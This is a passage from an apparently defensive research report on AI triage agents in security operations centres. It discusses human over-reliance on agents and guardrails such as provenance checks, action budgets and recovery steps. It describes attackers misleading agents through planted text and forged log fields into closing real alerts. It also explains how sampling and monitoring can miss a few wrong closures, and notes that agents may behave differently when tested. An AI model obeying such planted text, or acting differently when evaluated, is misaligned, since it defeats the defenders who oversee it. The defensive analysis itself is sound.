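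Practitioners said people skip reviews because they are exhausted and short of time, but also because they feel less responsible when an AI system shares the decision. Some thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, while others expected junior staff to benefit most from its help. If both are right, the staff who benefit most can't reliably check the model. Most practitioners wanted models to err towards false alarms, which a person can dismiss. That would reduce missed attacks, but the extra alerts would add to the pressure that leads people to skip reviews.

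### How approval becomes a habit

Most data on people approving agents' actions in advance comes from coding agents, which often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

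An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. They may pay more attention to an occasional large decision than to many small ones, but they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

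Experienced users are also more likely to let an agent run without manual approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier 2026 Anthropic study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share is over 40% among users with 750 or more sessions, according to notes on the study in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. Growing trust may not be the only reason. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, and some users may just have been changing that setting to suit themselves, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

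People also approve too many agent actions in settings other than hours-long coding sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. When the agent asked permission for each step, they approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what it should have done.

These results apply only partly to security work. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with automatic checks. SOC analysts expect attacks and know what many of them look like, but they also work through long runs of harmless cases, which is when the testers' attention declined. That decline is probably more applicable to a SOC than the 13.6% figure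 is. Bono's trial could not have shown much of a decline, because each analyst judged only 25 emails.

### Why the agent's summary is not an independent check

Suppose the agent reports that the clerk's old tablet kept retrying a saved password, and that a help desk ticket confirms a recent password change. An analyst who reads only this report will probably agree that the alert is harmless. The analyst is judging the same story that persuaded the agent, so an attacker who planted it does not need a different one to fool the analyst.

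A summary can also omit the evidence that would raise doubts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or added errors. Asking the agent to explain itself may not help either. One practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had seen models give sound reasoning for wrong answers.

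The original records would be more useful to the analyst if they included provenance, meaning the recorded origin of each piece of data. The analyst might see that the connecting device supplied its own name and that somebody opened the ticket through a public web form, so an outsider could have written both of the reassuring facts. The analyst would then know to phone the clerk or look for evidence that an outsider could not write, such as the login system's record of password changes.

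Reviewers can miss an agent's wrong decisions even when they have access to the original evidence. The analysts in Bono's trial could open screenshots, the full text and a list of links for every email, but those who saw the false verdict still missed 46% of the attacks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar failure among 36 people who supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

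Provenance labels might work better because they show analysts what needs checking. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. Nobody appears to have tested provenance labels on SOC analysts, so this benefit is a guess.

A SOC could also ask analysts to reach their own verdict before they see the agent's. This has reduced over-reliance on AI in other fields, but *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that such methods can make experienced analysts rely on AI too little. Its tool instead shows evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending a verdict. Both methods take more of the analyst's time than approving the agent's verdict, so a SOC could probably use them for only some of its alerts.

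### How well do people do without an agent?

Human triage also misses attacks. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large organisations face more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep up, and that in many organisations nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. An agent that reads every alert and misjudges some may still find more attacks than analysts who leave nearly half uninvestigated.

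The unaided analysts in Bono's trial opened every email and still missed 21% of the malicious ones. Only 42% of the emails they called malicious actually were, so they also raised many false alarms.

Adding a human reviewer can reduce the number of attacks a SOC finds, because the reviewer may dismiss a real attack. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model in which analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they examine. When they review every alert instead of about one in eight, false alarms fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

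AI assistance can also improve average performance. In a test of one vendor's product, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts with AI help finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. These averages are little evidence of how analysts respond when the AI is wrong.

Most of the error rates for agents and people can't be compared directly because they come from different tasks. For example, Tsegai and colleagues gave agents individual network alerts, while Anthropic's testers approved coding commands. Bono's trial allows a fairer comparison because everyone judged emails from the same collection. The table combines its results with Microsoft's internal estimate that the agent recognises about 80% of malicious emails.

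| Arrangement | Malicious emails missed |
|---|---|
| Analysts review every email without the agent | 21% |
| The agent closes emails it judges harmless, and analysts review the rest | 30% |
| Analysts review every email and see all the agent's verdicts | 19% |
| Analysts review every email, with the agent's harmless verdicts hidden | 13% |

In the second arrangement, the agent closes 20% of the malicious emails, and analysts wrongly dismiss 12% of the remaining 80%, or about another 10% of the total. The last row assumes that analysts would do as well as the unaided group and would not guess the hidden verdicts. These are rough estimates from a small trial. After Bono adjusted for experience, the difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant.

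With these figures, automatic closure matches unaided analysts if the agent recognises about 90% of malicious emails. It recognised all eleven in the trial's original collection. At that rate, the misses in the second row would fall to 12%, with far less work for analysts. A good agent may well be safer than a tired analyst on ordinary phishing. But an attacker who has found a way to mislead the agent can keep sending the kind of email it fails to recognise, and its average accuracy on emails from other senders does not protect against that.

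## Which limits on the agent reduce the damage?

A safe design has to assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the agent and that a reviewer will sometimes accept the agent's wrong conclusion. The remaining protection is to limit the damage that conclusion can cause. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because text that misleads the model can also lead it to ignore a rule in its instructions.

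*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out authorised test attacks, distinguishes rules in the model's instructions from separate software that checks every proposed action. A rule makes a forbidden action less likely, but planted text can still overcome it. The software stops the action from running, even when an attacker fully controls the model.

Suppose a SOC instructs its agent never to disable service accounts, and planted text overcomes the instruction 5% of the time. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once. If software outside the model blocks any attempt to disable a service account, the chance is zero however often the attacker tries, provided that the software correctly recognises service accounts and the agent has no other way to disable them.

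### Seven limits

| Limit | In the payroll example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can read login records and edit alerts, but cannot read payroll data or disable accounts | It wrongly closes the alert |
| Separate identities for reading and acting | One agent investigates, and a separate service holds the credentials to disable accounts | The agent passes on a false finding |
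| No power to write suppression rules | The agent can suggest ignoring old tablets, but an engineer has to adopt the rule | The engineer adopts a bad rule |
| Protected assets | Software refuses every request to disable the service account that runs the payroll | An intruder using that account stays logged in until a person acts |
| Action budget | The agent may disable at most three accounts a minute | The first few actions hit the wrong people |
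| Reversible actions that expire | The clerk's account unlocks after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends the lock | A real intruder waits for the lock to end |
| Approval for high-impact steps | An analyst has to agree before the agent resets every password in the finance department | The analyst approves a wrong action |

Giving the investigating agent and the acting service separate identities helps only if the agent can send the service little information. A paragraph of findings can carry the attacker's explanation to the service, as it did from Seer to Cursor. If the agent can send only an action name and a log record number, the service can look up everything else itself.

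Suppression rules need the same care as any other change to the defences. For the rules that constrain an agent, Addington recommends that a colleague review each change, that the team replay old cases against the new version, and that emergency rules expire. This process would also suit suppression rules. Replaying past attacks would show whether a suppression rule, such as an exception for old tablets, would have hidden any of them, but not whether it would hide a new kind of attack.

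A list of protected assets prevents an agent from isolating a domain controller, but it also protects an intruder who has reached the controller. The software that enforces the list should therefore urgently alert a person when it refuses a request to isolate a protected asset.

Expiry matters most when nobody is watching, because a mistaken block on Friday evening could otherwise last until Monday. But some actions, such as wiping a laptop, can't be undone, and even unlocking an account doesn't reverse the harm of a payroll deadline missed while it was locked. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes a response agent for SOCs, lists guaranteed reversal among the five things security chiefs consistently asked about. That system allows reversible containment only after a second AI agent has checked it, although planted text that misled the first agent might also mislead the second.

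An analyst's approval should apply to one exact action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage containers, ties each approval to a particular tool and its exact inputs, and sets it to expire. An agent with permission to block one address can't use it to block another. The approver also sees a preview of the change. People may still approve requests out of habit, so a SOC should ask for approval rarely, and only when a mistake would do serious harm.

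### Action budgets

An action budget caps how many disruptive actions an agent may take in a given time or on given assets. It limits the damage even when no one knows which actions are wrong. For example, a misled agent that disables one account every two seconds would disable 300 in ten minutes, but at most 30 with a budget of three a minute.

A per-minute cap on an agent's actions is not enough by itself, because three actions a minute still allows 180 an hour and 4,320 a day. Addington's system, Agent-Lock, refers the decision to a person when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in 60 seconds. An agent that took exactly three a minute would never trigger that rule. A second cap, such as 40 actions a day, would stop it after 14 minutes. Agent-Lock's design also provides for quotas on particular assets and identities.

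A limit on the number of actions treats a laptop and a payroll server alike. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and subtracts that score from the agent's budget before an action on the resource runs. If a laptop scores 0.02 and the payroll server 0.5, a budget of 0.6 allows an agent to isolate 30 laptops, or the server and five laptops. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second can't exceed what remains of the first one's budget. That rule would not have stopped the Sentry attack, which involved no delegation.

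Attackers can also use up a budget deliberately. If they set off 60 convincing decoys and the agent responds to three a minute, a real case queued behind them waits 20 minutes. A SOC can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for its most important systems and alerting a person when the rest runs out. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) similarly requires an agent to stop, escalate or reverse its changes when it reaches a fixed budget.

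*Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds other reasons to stop an agent and pass the incident to a person, including repeated refusals of the agent's requests and a change that doesn't improve the original problem. An agent that keeps asking to disable protected accounts, for example, is probably faulty or misled.

### Which address may the agent block?

Action budgets limit how many wrong actions an agent can take, and provenance rules can prevent some of those actions. For example, a rule can require the agent to take any address it blocks from a trusted field of the original record, never from free text.

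In the payroll example, the login service takes the source address from the network connection and puts it in its own field. The username field holds whatever the person typed. Suppose the intruder typed a sentence there that blames the branch office's address for the attack, and the agent believes it. The rule would work as follows:

1. The agent asks to block the branch office's address and gives the number of the login record it relied on.
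2. Software outside the model fetches the original record.
3. The software reads the source address field and ignores the username and all other text.
4. The two addresses differ, so the software refuses the request.

A stricter version lets the agent give only the record number, and the software fills in the address. Nguyen's main defence relied on the same kind of rule.

Checking only the format of an address is a weak limit on the agent. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model picks from six kinds of action and other software writes the actual commands. That software checks that the address has a valid format, which stops an attacker from inserting a command. But the check doesn't protect the network gateway, whose address also has a valid format. The paper acknowledges that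 an attacker can still influence the choice of action and target.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies provenance rules to every input of every tool. If an agent emails someone a summary of a web page, it may use text from the page in the message but not to choose the recipient. Under similar rules in a SOC, an agent could include a suspicious username in a ticket's notes but could not use it to choose which account to disable.

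On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks in which agents encounter planted instructions, the method stopped every attack with the three strongest models, but the agents completed only 38% to 46% of their ordinary tasks. The software has to work out where each value came from, and on 20 real tools it was right only 77% of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct origins in smaller diagnostic tests, the method stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate work. A SOC may find labelling easier, because engineers can classify the fields of a log in advance.

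This rule is harder to apply in a SOC than in the email example, because a user can name an email's recipient but nobody can name an attacker's address before the attack. The address has to come from records of the attack, so the rule depends on separating the fields that outsiders write from those that the defenders' own systems fill in.

### When the trusted field is forged

The rule can't help if the trusted field is false. If forged packets appear to come from the company's bank, the addresses will match and the software will block the bank.

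An attacker can sometimes fake a source address without forging packets. A web service behind a load balancer, which spreads visitors across several servers, often takes the visitor's address from a line in the web request. If the load balancer doesn't overwrite that line, the visitor can write any address there, and a field that looks trusted then contains an outsider's text.

Even a correct address can be the wrong thing to block. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that cloud providers may reassign an attacker's address to a harmless service, and recommends investigating addresses before blocking them. (The title uses the US government's official term for AI.)

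*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a simulated attack in which one computer was receiving both the intruder's control traffic and the organisation's own monitoring data, on different ports. The agent blocked only the port the intruder was using. Blocking the whole address would also have cut off the monitoring.

The precautions that defenders adopted for intrusion-prevention systems, such as lists of addresses never to block, would reduce the harm from a forged field. The software can also require a matching record from a second system, such as the firewall.

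### Agent-Lock

Agent-Lock, which Addington presented in February 2026, combines many of these limits. It sits between the agent and the tools that make changes, and applies three checks:

- **Before the agent reads a log record**, Agent-Lock removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction and labels each field with its origin.
- **When the agent proposes an action**, Agent-Lock compares it with the organisation's lists of assets, accounts and approved changes. A high-impact action also needs evidence from a sufficiently trusted source.
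- **Across a series of actions**, Agent-Lock enforces budgets and blocks any sequence that would cut off essential monitoring or login systems.

Agent-Lock then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. The checks add an average of 54 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

Addington tested only the second check, using GPT-4 on 50 artificial cases and running each case five times. Twenty cases contained real threats, 15 contained unusual but harmless activity, and 15 were adversarial. Ten of the adversarial cases contained planted text, and the other five contained forged logs that made internal machines look responsible.

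| Result | Agent alone | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action taken on real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmful or wrong action on harmless cases | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmful or wrong action on adversarial cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock also refused 6% of valid actions. That is a modest price if a person quickly handles the refusals, but otherwise those attacks continue.

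Much of the benefit seems to come from checking provenance. When Addington turned off the provenance part of the check, the planted text succeeded in eight of the ten cases, compared with none when that part was on. The agent's requests were correctly formatted in both conditions, so the format check would not have rejected them.

It is hard to reconcile this result with the table, though, because 80% of the planted texts succeeded with part of Agent-Lock still running, while an agent with no protection went wrong in only 22% of adversarial runs. The table's percentages may be shares of all 250 runs, not of the 75 adversarial ones, in which case 22% would mean 55 of the 75, or 73%. Addington's definition of the measure as a share of the relevant cases suggests otherwise, but 22% of 250 is a whole number and 22% of 75 is not.

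The zeros don't depend on that question, but they come from only 15 adversarial cases. A defence that failed on 18% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 15. Repeating each case five times adds little evidence, because the same planted text tends to produce the same result.

### How far Agent-Lock's guarantee goes

Addington also proves that no disruptive action can reach a "Tier-0" asset, such as a domain controller, if an attacker manipulates at most one log record per decision. The proof is short because Agent-Lock blocks every such action whatever the logs contain.

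For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't really depend on the assumption that an attacker forges only one record. That assumption matters for less critical assets, where Agent-Lock weighs the evidence before it allows an action, but it is unrealistic there. The intruder in the payroll example created 25 login records in a few minutes, and an attacker who can write to two trusted sources can make them appear to confirm each other.

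The guarantee depends on correct asset labels. Agent-Lock treats an unlisted machine as Tier-0, but a wrong label removes the protection. Agent-Lock updates its list every hour and may keep a stored copy for another hour, so a server that has just become critical could go unprotected for up to two hours. The gap would be longer if nobody updated the inventory. An attacker who could edit the inventory could also remove the protection.

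The guarantee covers only actions that someone has classed as disruptive. Addington's examples include isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user's access and changing access rules, but not blocking an address. Unless the SOC adds address blocking, the guarantee doesn't cover Addington's hypothetical agent that blocks the DNS server. The third check might catch that mistake, but Addington has not tested it.

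The provenance check in Addington's sample code relies on the model to name a source in its request, and the software then looks up that source's trust score. A misled model could name a trusted source for a claim that came from a username. To prevent this, the software would have to fetch the record itself.

Trust scores also change after each incident. The new score is (1 − η) times the old one, plus η if the source's evidence led to a good outcome, where η sets how fast the score changes. Suppose η is 0.1, a source starts at 0.3 and high-impact actions require 0.8. Twelve good outcomes in a row would take the source past the threshold. An attacker might stage twelve minor attacks that the source reports correctly, then use the source for a false report.

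### PocketAgents

PocketAgents also keeps the decision to act outside the model. Each agent has a file that lists the actions it may request and the details it must report. The software rejects a report if a required detail is missing or the requested action is not on the list.

Barbieri and colleagues ran it against a simulated ransomware group in a small company network. One agent looked for the intruder's control channel, and another looked for stolen data leaving the network. Each agent ran three times with each of three models, for a total of 18 trials.

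| Outcome | Trials | What happened to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Valid block | 13 | The attack stayed on one machine, and no files were stolen |
| Report rejected for its format | 4 | The attack reached seven machines, and four files were stolen |
| Valid report that requested no action | 1 | The attack reached seven machines, and four files were stolen |

The agent issued its blocks 26 to 76 seconds after it began investigating, and all were on the right target. GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six trials, but GPT-4o mini did so in only two of six, so the strict format hindered containment much less with the better model.

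Rejecting a badly formatted report prevents an unclear action, but it also lets the attack continue. In one rejected trial, the model produced eight reports during its investigation but omitted the report from its final answer. Acting on an earlier report would have been risky, because the model's conclusion might have changed. A SOC would need to pass such a case to a person or a fixed playbook immediately, and would need the same fallback if the model were unavailable. Another 18 planned trials never reached the investigation because the AI providers rejected the requests over outdated model names or unsupported settings.

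The trials included no harmless activity, so they can't show how often PocketAgents would block something by mistake. Barbieri and colleagues also left planted text out of the experiment. They proposed a third check, which requires the target to appear in the telemetry the agent retrieved, but applied it only after the trials. If the check accepted a match in any field, an attacker could pass it by putting the target's name in a username.

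### Checks on actions don't stop wrong closures

Software that checks an agent's actions has nothing to block when the agent wrongly decides that no action is needed. In the PocketAgents trial that ended without a request for action, the software worked as intended when it accepted a valid report that found no confirmed attack. The intruder then took over seven machines.

Agent-Lock's published rules also don't cover closing an alert, and Addington counted a violation only when the agent did something destructive or incorrect. An attacker who wants the agent to do nothing therefore doesn't have to get past these checks.

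The FBI reports that attackers using AI tools may put terms such as "authorized" and "security-scan" in the field that identifies the browser, where a triage agent would read them. The FBI does not establish that the words are meant for AI agents. They might be aimed at human analysts or simple filters, but an agent could still accept them as a reason to close an alert.

A SOC can close part of the gap by setting specific rules for when the agent may dismiss an alert. For example, the agent could be allowed to dismiss the payroll alert only if the login system's own record confirms a recent password change. A help desk ticket would not be enough, because anyone could have opened it. This goes further than the rule that Tsegai and colleagues used, because it also depends on who could have written the evidence. The alert queue would be longer, because many harmless events have no trustworthy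 record to explain them.

The SOC could also bar the agent from closing certain alerts, such as those about disabled security tools or protected assets. If these made up 10% of the 5,000 alerts an agent closes each day, and a person needed three minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 25 hours of staff time a day. That is about three full shifts, compared with about 31 to review all 5,000.

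An action budget is much less useful for closing alerts than for isolating machines. Isolations are rare, so a sudden burst stands out, but a cap high enough to allow 5,000 routine alert closures a day would not stop an attacker who needs only five.

Official guidance barely addresses this danger. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* recommends human approval for high-impact or "state-changing" actions and warns about instructions planted in logs. But its example of a SOC presents an organisation's growing confidence in its platform's ability to suppress false positives as a benefit. It does not mention that an attacker could make a real alert look like a false positive.

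### The case for acting without approval

Waiting for a person gives an intruder more time, and intruders are getting faster. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found AI tools search more thoroughly than human attackers, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

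The FBI's December 5 notice advises organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and to have staff review the activity afterwards. PocketAgents blocked attacks in about a minute, far less time than an analyst needs to investigate one serious alert.

Whether speed is worth the risk depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a 15-minute delay causes $5,000 of damage on average if the attack is real. Wrongly locking the clerk's account for half an hour costs $50, and wrongly isolating the payroll server on payday costs $20,000. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, acting at once is cheaper on average when

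*p* × cost of delay > (1 − *p*) × cost of a mistake

This holds for the clerk's account whenever *p* is above 1%, but for the server only when *p* is above 80%. An attacker who misleads the agent can raise its estimate of *p* as high as necessary, but can't change how much harm locking one account for half an hour does. A limit on the harm each action can do therefore still works when the agent's judgement fails.

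The speed argument also supports automatic containment more than it supports AI agents. Microsoft's Defender was already containing some attacks automatically in 2023. The NCSC notes that AI-driven attacks are currently noisy and easy to detect, so fixed rules may catch many of them, although future tools could be stealthier. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, does not think autonomous AI defence is mature enough to rely on yet, but Futurescot reports that the agency envisions defensive agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed.

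Official guidance allows only narrow automatic responses. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommended separating "Reader" and "Actuator" roles and preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs. The guidance says that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval, and that organisations should prioritise reversibility over efficiency.

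It is debatable whether any triage agents meet the "low-risk" test, since these agents decide whether an attack is real. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (July 2026) is easier to apply. It recommends automated triage for internet-facing services, along with automated responses that are pre-approved, narrowly scoped and reversible. Locking one employee's account for half an hour fits that description, unlike resetting every password in the company.

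A second rule in the FBI's notice is that any internal system that reads untrusted outside information must be unable to change records or settings without human validation. Taken literally, this would stop a triage agent from closing alerts or isolating machines by itself, which seems to conflict with the notice's call for speed.

A SOC can follow both rules if a fixed detection rule, not the agent, triggers the first response. In the payroll example, the rule that counts failed logins could lock the clerk's account for 30 minutes as soon as the login succeeds. During the lock, the agent would gather evidence and an analyst would decide whether to extend it. An outsider without the clerk's password couldn't trigger the lock from an unfamiliar address, because the rule requires a successful login from the same address as the failures. If an old tablet caused the failures, the clerk would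 lose access for half an hour on a Sunday night.

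## How would defenders notice a misled agent and recover?

If the agent wrongly closes the alert about the payroll clerk's account, nothing in the SOC looks wrong on Monday morning. The agent used valid credentials and a permission it was supposed to have, and the alert is no longer in the queue.

SOCs often catch intruders because a stolen account starts behaving unusually. A triage agent closes alerts all day, so one more closure is not unusual. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss someone impersonating an agent until something else reveals them.

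The agent's performance figures may not reveal the problem either. Microsoft's performance page for its triage agent shows daily activity, average time to triage and the computing capacity used, but no error rate. When the agent wrongly closes an alert quickly, the average time improves.

Some systems leave even less for a person to notice. At Elastic, which sells a SIEM, fixed queries close obvious false positives and AI agents investigate only the rest. If a query closed a real attack, there would be no agent's explanation to check. *SENTINEL-RL* archives whatever its agent does not escalate for optional human review, but a busy team is unlikely to open the archive unless someone schedules the work. It sends cases to a person when the agent is uncertain, but an agent that has accepted a false explanation may be quite certain.

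Defenders therefore have to look for errors deliberately. Five checks can help:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examine a random sample of closed alerts | Errors that affect many alerts | A handful of wrong closures |
| Stage known test attacks | Kinds of attack the agent fails to recognise | Manipulated text unlike any in the tests |
| Get a second verdict from a system that cannot see the first | Errors peculiar to one model or method | False evidence that convinces both systems |
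| Track closure rates by alert type and source | Large or sudden changes | A few extra closures in a busy category |
| Record the evidence and rules behind each decision | Other cases that relied on the same false evidence | An error that nobody has noticed yet |

### How much does a random sample catch?

Suppose a reviewer re-examines a random 2% of closed alerts and always recognises an error. Each wrongly closed alert then has a 98% chance of escaping review, and the chance of catching at least one of *n* wrong closures is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is about 10% for five wrong closures and 87% for one hundred.

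Sampling is therefore good at finding a broad failure, such as an update that makes the agent dismiss every alert about new inbox rules. It will probably miss an intruder who needs the agent to close only five alerts. It can also be slow. If a false lesson causes three wrong closures a week, the SOC needs about 12 weeks to have an even chance of catching one.

Larger samples soon take a lot of review time. For an agent that closes 5,000 alerts a day, a 2% sample means 100 reviews a day, or five hours' work at three minutes each. To have an even chance of catching at least one of five wrong closures, defenders would need to sample about 13% of the alerts, which would take more than 32 hours of work a day.

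The SOC can do better by distributing the same 100 reviews unevenly. Suppose 200 of the day's closures involve payroll and finance accounts. If reviewers check 50 of these and spread the other 50 reviews across all remaining closures, they have a 76% chance of catching at least one of five wrong closures in payroll and finance. But the chance falls to about 5% if the five wrong closures are elsewhere, so the SOC has to guess correctly what an attacker wants.

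Real reviewers also make mistakes. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's false verdict caught only 54% of the planted misses. At that rate, the chance of noticing a failure that affects one hundred alerts falls from 87% to about 66%, which is a good reason to hide the agent's verdict from the reviewer. Reviewers need to see the surrounding records too, because Tsegai and colleagues found that three of their 225 attack alerts had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

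### Test attacks

A SOC can stage harmless attacks whose correct verdict it already knows. For example, a tester could make 24 failed logins to a dummy payroll account, then log in successfully and check that the alert reaches an analyst. This tests a particular kind of attack on demand, while a random sample might not include one for months.

Testing an agent only with attacks that contain no manipulated text can make it look safer than it is. In Canale's experiment, Gemini 4 kept 24 attacks open when they had no cover stories, but closed about four of them when cover stories were added. Tests that plant only crude commands can also mislead, because such commands never worked in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling task, while false claims of authority often did.

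Testers should therefore write cover stories that suit their own organisation, such as a false maintenance notice, and revise the ones that fail. They should also disguise the tests, because the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. For example, the agent might treat an account called "test-payroll" differently from a real one. Afterwards, testers need to remove the staged cases from the case history, or the agent may use them as precedents.

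### A second verdict

The results from Tsegai and colleagues suggest how much a second, independent verdict could add. The best of their five approaches escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts, but 199 were escalated by at least one of the five. Acting on any single escalation would also raise more false alarms, because 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts were escalated by at least one approach.

All five approaches used the same model, and the test did not include planted text. A cover story that misleads one approach could well mislead the others, so the second system should rely on evidence that outsiders can't write. It could be a fixed rule rather than an AI agent, such as one that reopens any login alert the agent attributed to a password change if the login system has no record of that change.

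A second agent that sees the first one's verdict may correct false alarms but not missed attacks. In the system that Tsegai and colleagues built, the agent that makes the final decision correctly overturned the first agent's proposal on 31 of 1,247 alerts. All 31 were harmless alerts that the first agent had proposed to escalate. The deciding agent never overturned a proposal to dismiss an attack, so the system's low miss rate came from the first agent's investigation, not from the review. In a test on another dataset, the proposing, challenging and deciding agents all agreed to dismiss an attack after a search that had returned only the original alert.

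### Closure rates and decision records

A large enough change in how often the agent closes alerts can reveal a problem. Suppose the agent normally closes about 160 of 200 login alerts a day. That number could vary by five or ten from day to day, so fifty wrong closures would stand out but five would not. Separate counts for each source make small changes easier to notice. For example, five closures in one day would stand out for an address that normally causes one a month.

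The SOC should also count the alerts its detection rules raise, because a lasting suppression rule can stop an alert from being created without changing the closure rate. A shift in either number may have an innocent cause, such as new software, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack.

Decision records are most useful once someone has found the first error. If an analyst discovers that a help desk ticket was false, good records let them list every closure that relied on it. The records should include the alert as the agent received it, each search and its results, the versions of the model and its instructions, and any stored lessons or rules that applied. Tsegai and colleagues' system keeps much of this in a ledger where agents can add entries but can't overwrite old ones. The ledger also distinguishes a search that found nothing from a search that failed.

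An agent's case summary is a poor substitute for these records. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) describes agents that can replace their summary of a case when another alert arrives, until an analyst takes the case. The summary an analyst sees may therefore differ from the one that influenced an earlier decision.

Software can at least flag weak explanations. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes a language model that reviews SOC reports and criticises false-positive conclusions based on bare statements such as "this poses no issue". Such a reviewer would probably be less useful against a detailed cover story.

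### Recovery in order

Once defenders suspect that someone has misled the agent, they need to plan the order of their recovery steps, because some repairs destroy evidence that later steps require.

1. Stop the agent's powers without losing monitoring. The SOC pauses the agent and any playbooks that act on its labels, while detection rules continue to raise alerts. Setting up Microsoft's agent turns off the built-in rules that used to resolve its types of alert. Turning those rules back on would shorten the queue, but only by closing alerts that nobody had examined.
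2. Copy the agent's logs, memory and settings. In Microsoft's product, removing the agent deletes all its feedback, although the history of past incidents remains. An administrator who removes the agent in a hurry could lose the evidence of who taught it a false lesson.
3. Remove false lessons, rules and documents. Microsoft's feedback page lists who submitted each lesson, when, and for which alert. Wrong closures need correcting too. Elastic's agents read how analysts closed cases under the same detection rule over the past 30 days, so a restarted agent could learn from its own mistakes. Restoring an earlier version of the agent is quicker but also discards any good lessons learned since.
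4. Replace the credentials of the agent and its connectors, and cancel the old ones. Microsoft lets administrators give the agent a new identity after setup. If an intruder may already have the credentials, this step should come first.
5. Reopen the cases that the agent closed since the last point at which the SOC had good reason to trust it, such as the day before someone saved the first false lesson. At 5,000 closures a day, two weeks' worth is 70,000 cases, or 3,500 hours of work at three minutes each. Analysts should start with cases that share the false evidence or involve important systems.
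6. Reverse harmful actions where possible, for example by unlocking accounts, reconnecting computers and undoing changes to settings. Defenders should find these actions in the records of the affected systems, because a misled agent may report a harmful repair as a success. They should also check each action before they reverse it, since some blocks may be holding back a real intruder.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations develop and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent. They also recommend automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and being able to restore a version known to work. Their guidance does not organise these measures into a recovery plan or report how well they worked in an exercise.

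### Triage by hand

People have to triage new alerts throughout the recovery, and they may be much slower than the agent. Elastic reports that its agents take less than three minutes to finish an investigation that takes a person 30. At 30 minutes each, one analyst can complete 16 investigations in an eight-hour shift. If 200 alerts a day need a full investigation, the SOC needs about 13 analysts on duty each day. A team that had shrunk to four would complete only 64, and the backlog would grow by 136 alerts a day.

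According to ReversingLabs, the security company Red Canary had no agents three years ago and now runs 75% of its SOC with them. If people do the remaining quarter of the work, switching off the agents would roughly quadruple their load. A SOC in that position would have to use fixed rules to rank the queue, investigate alerts about its most important systems first and let some alerts wait.

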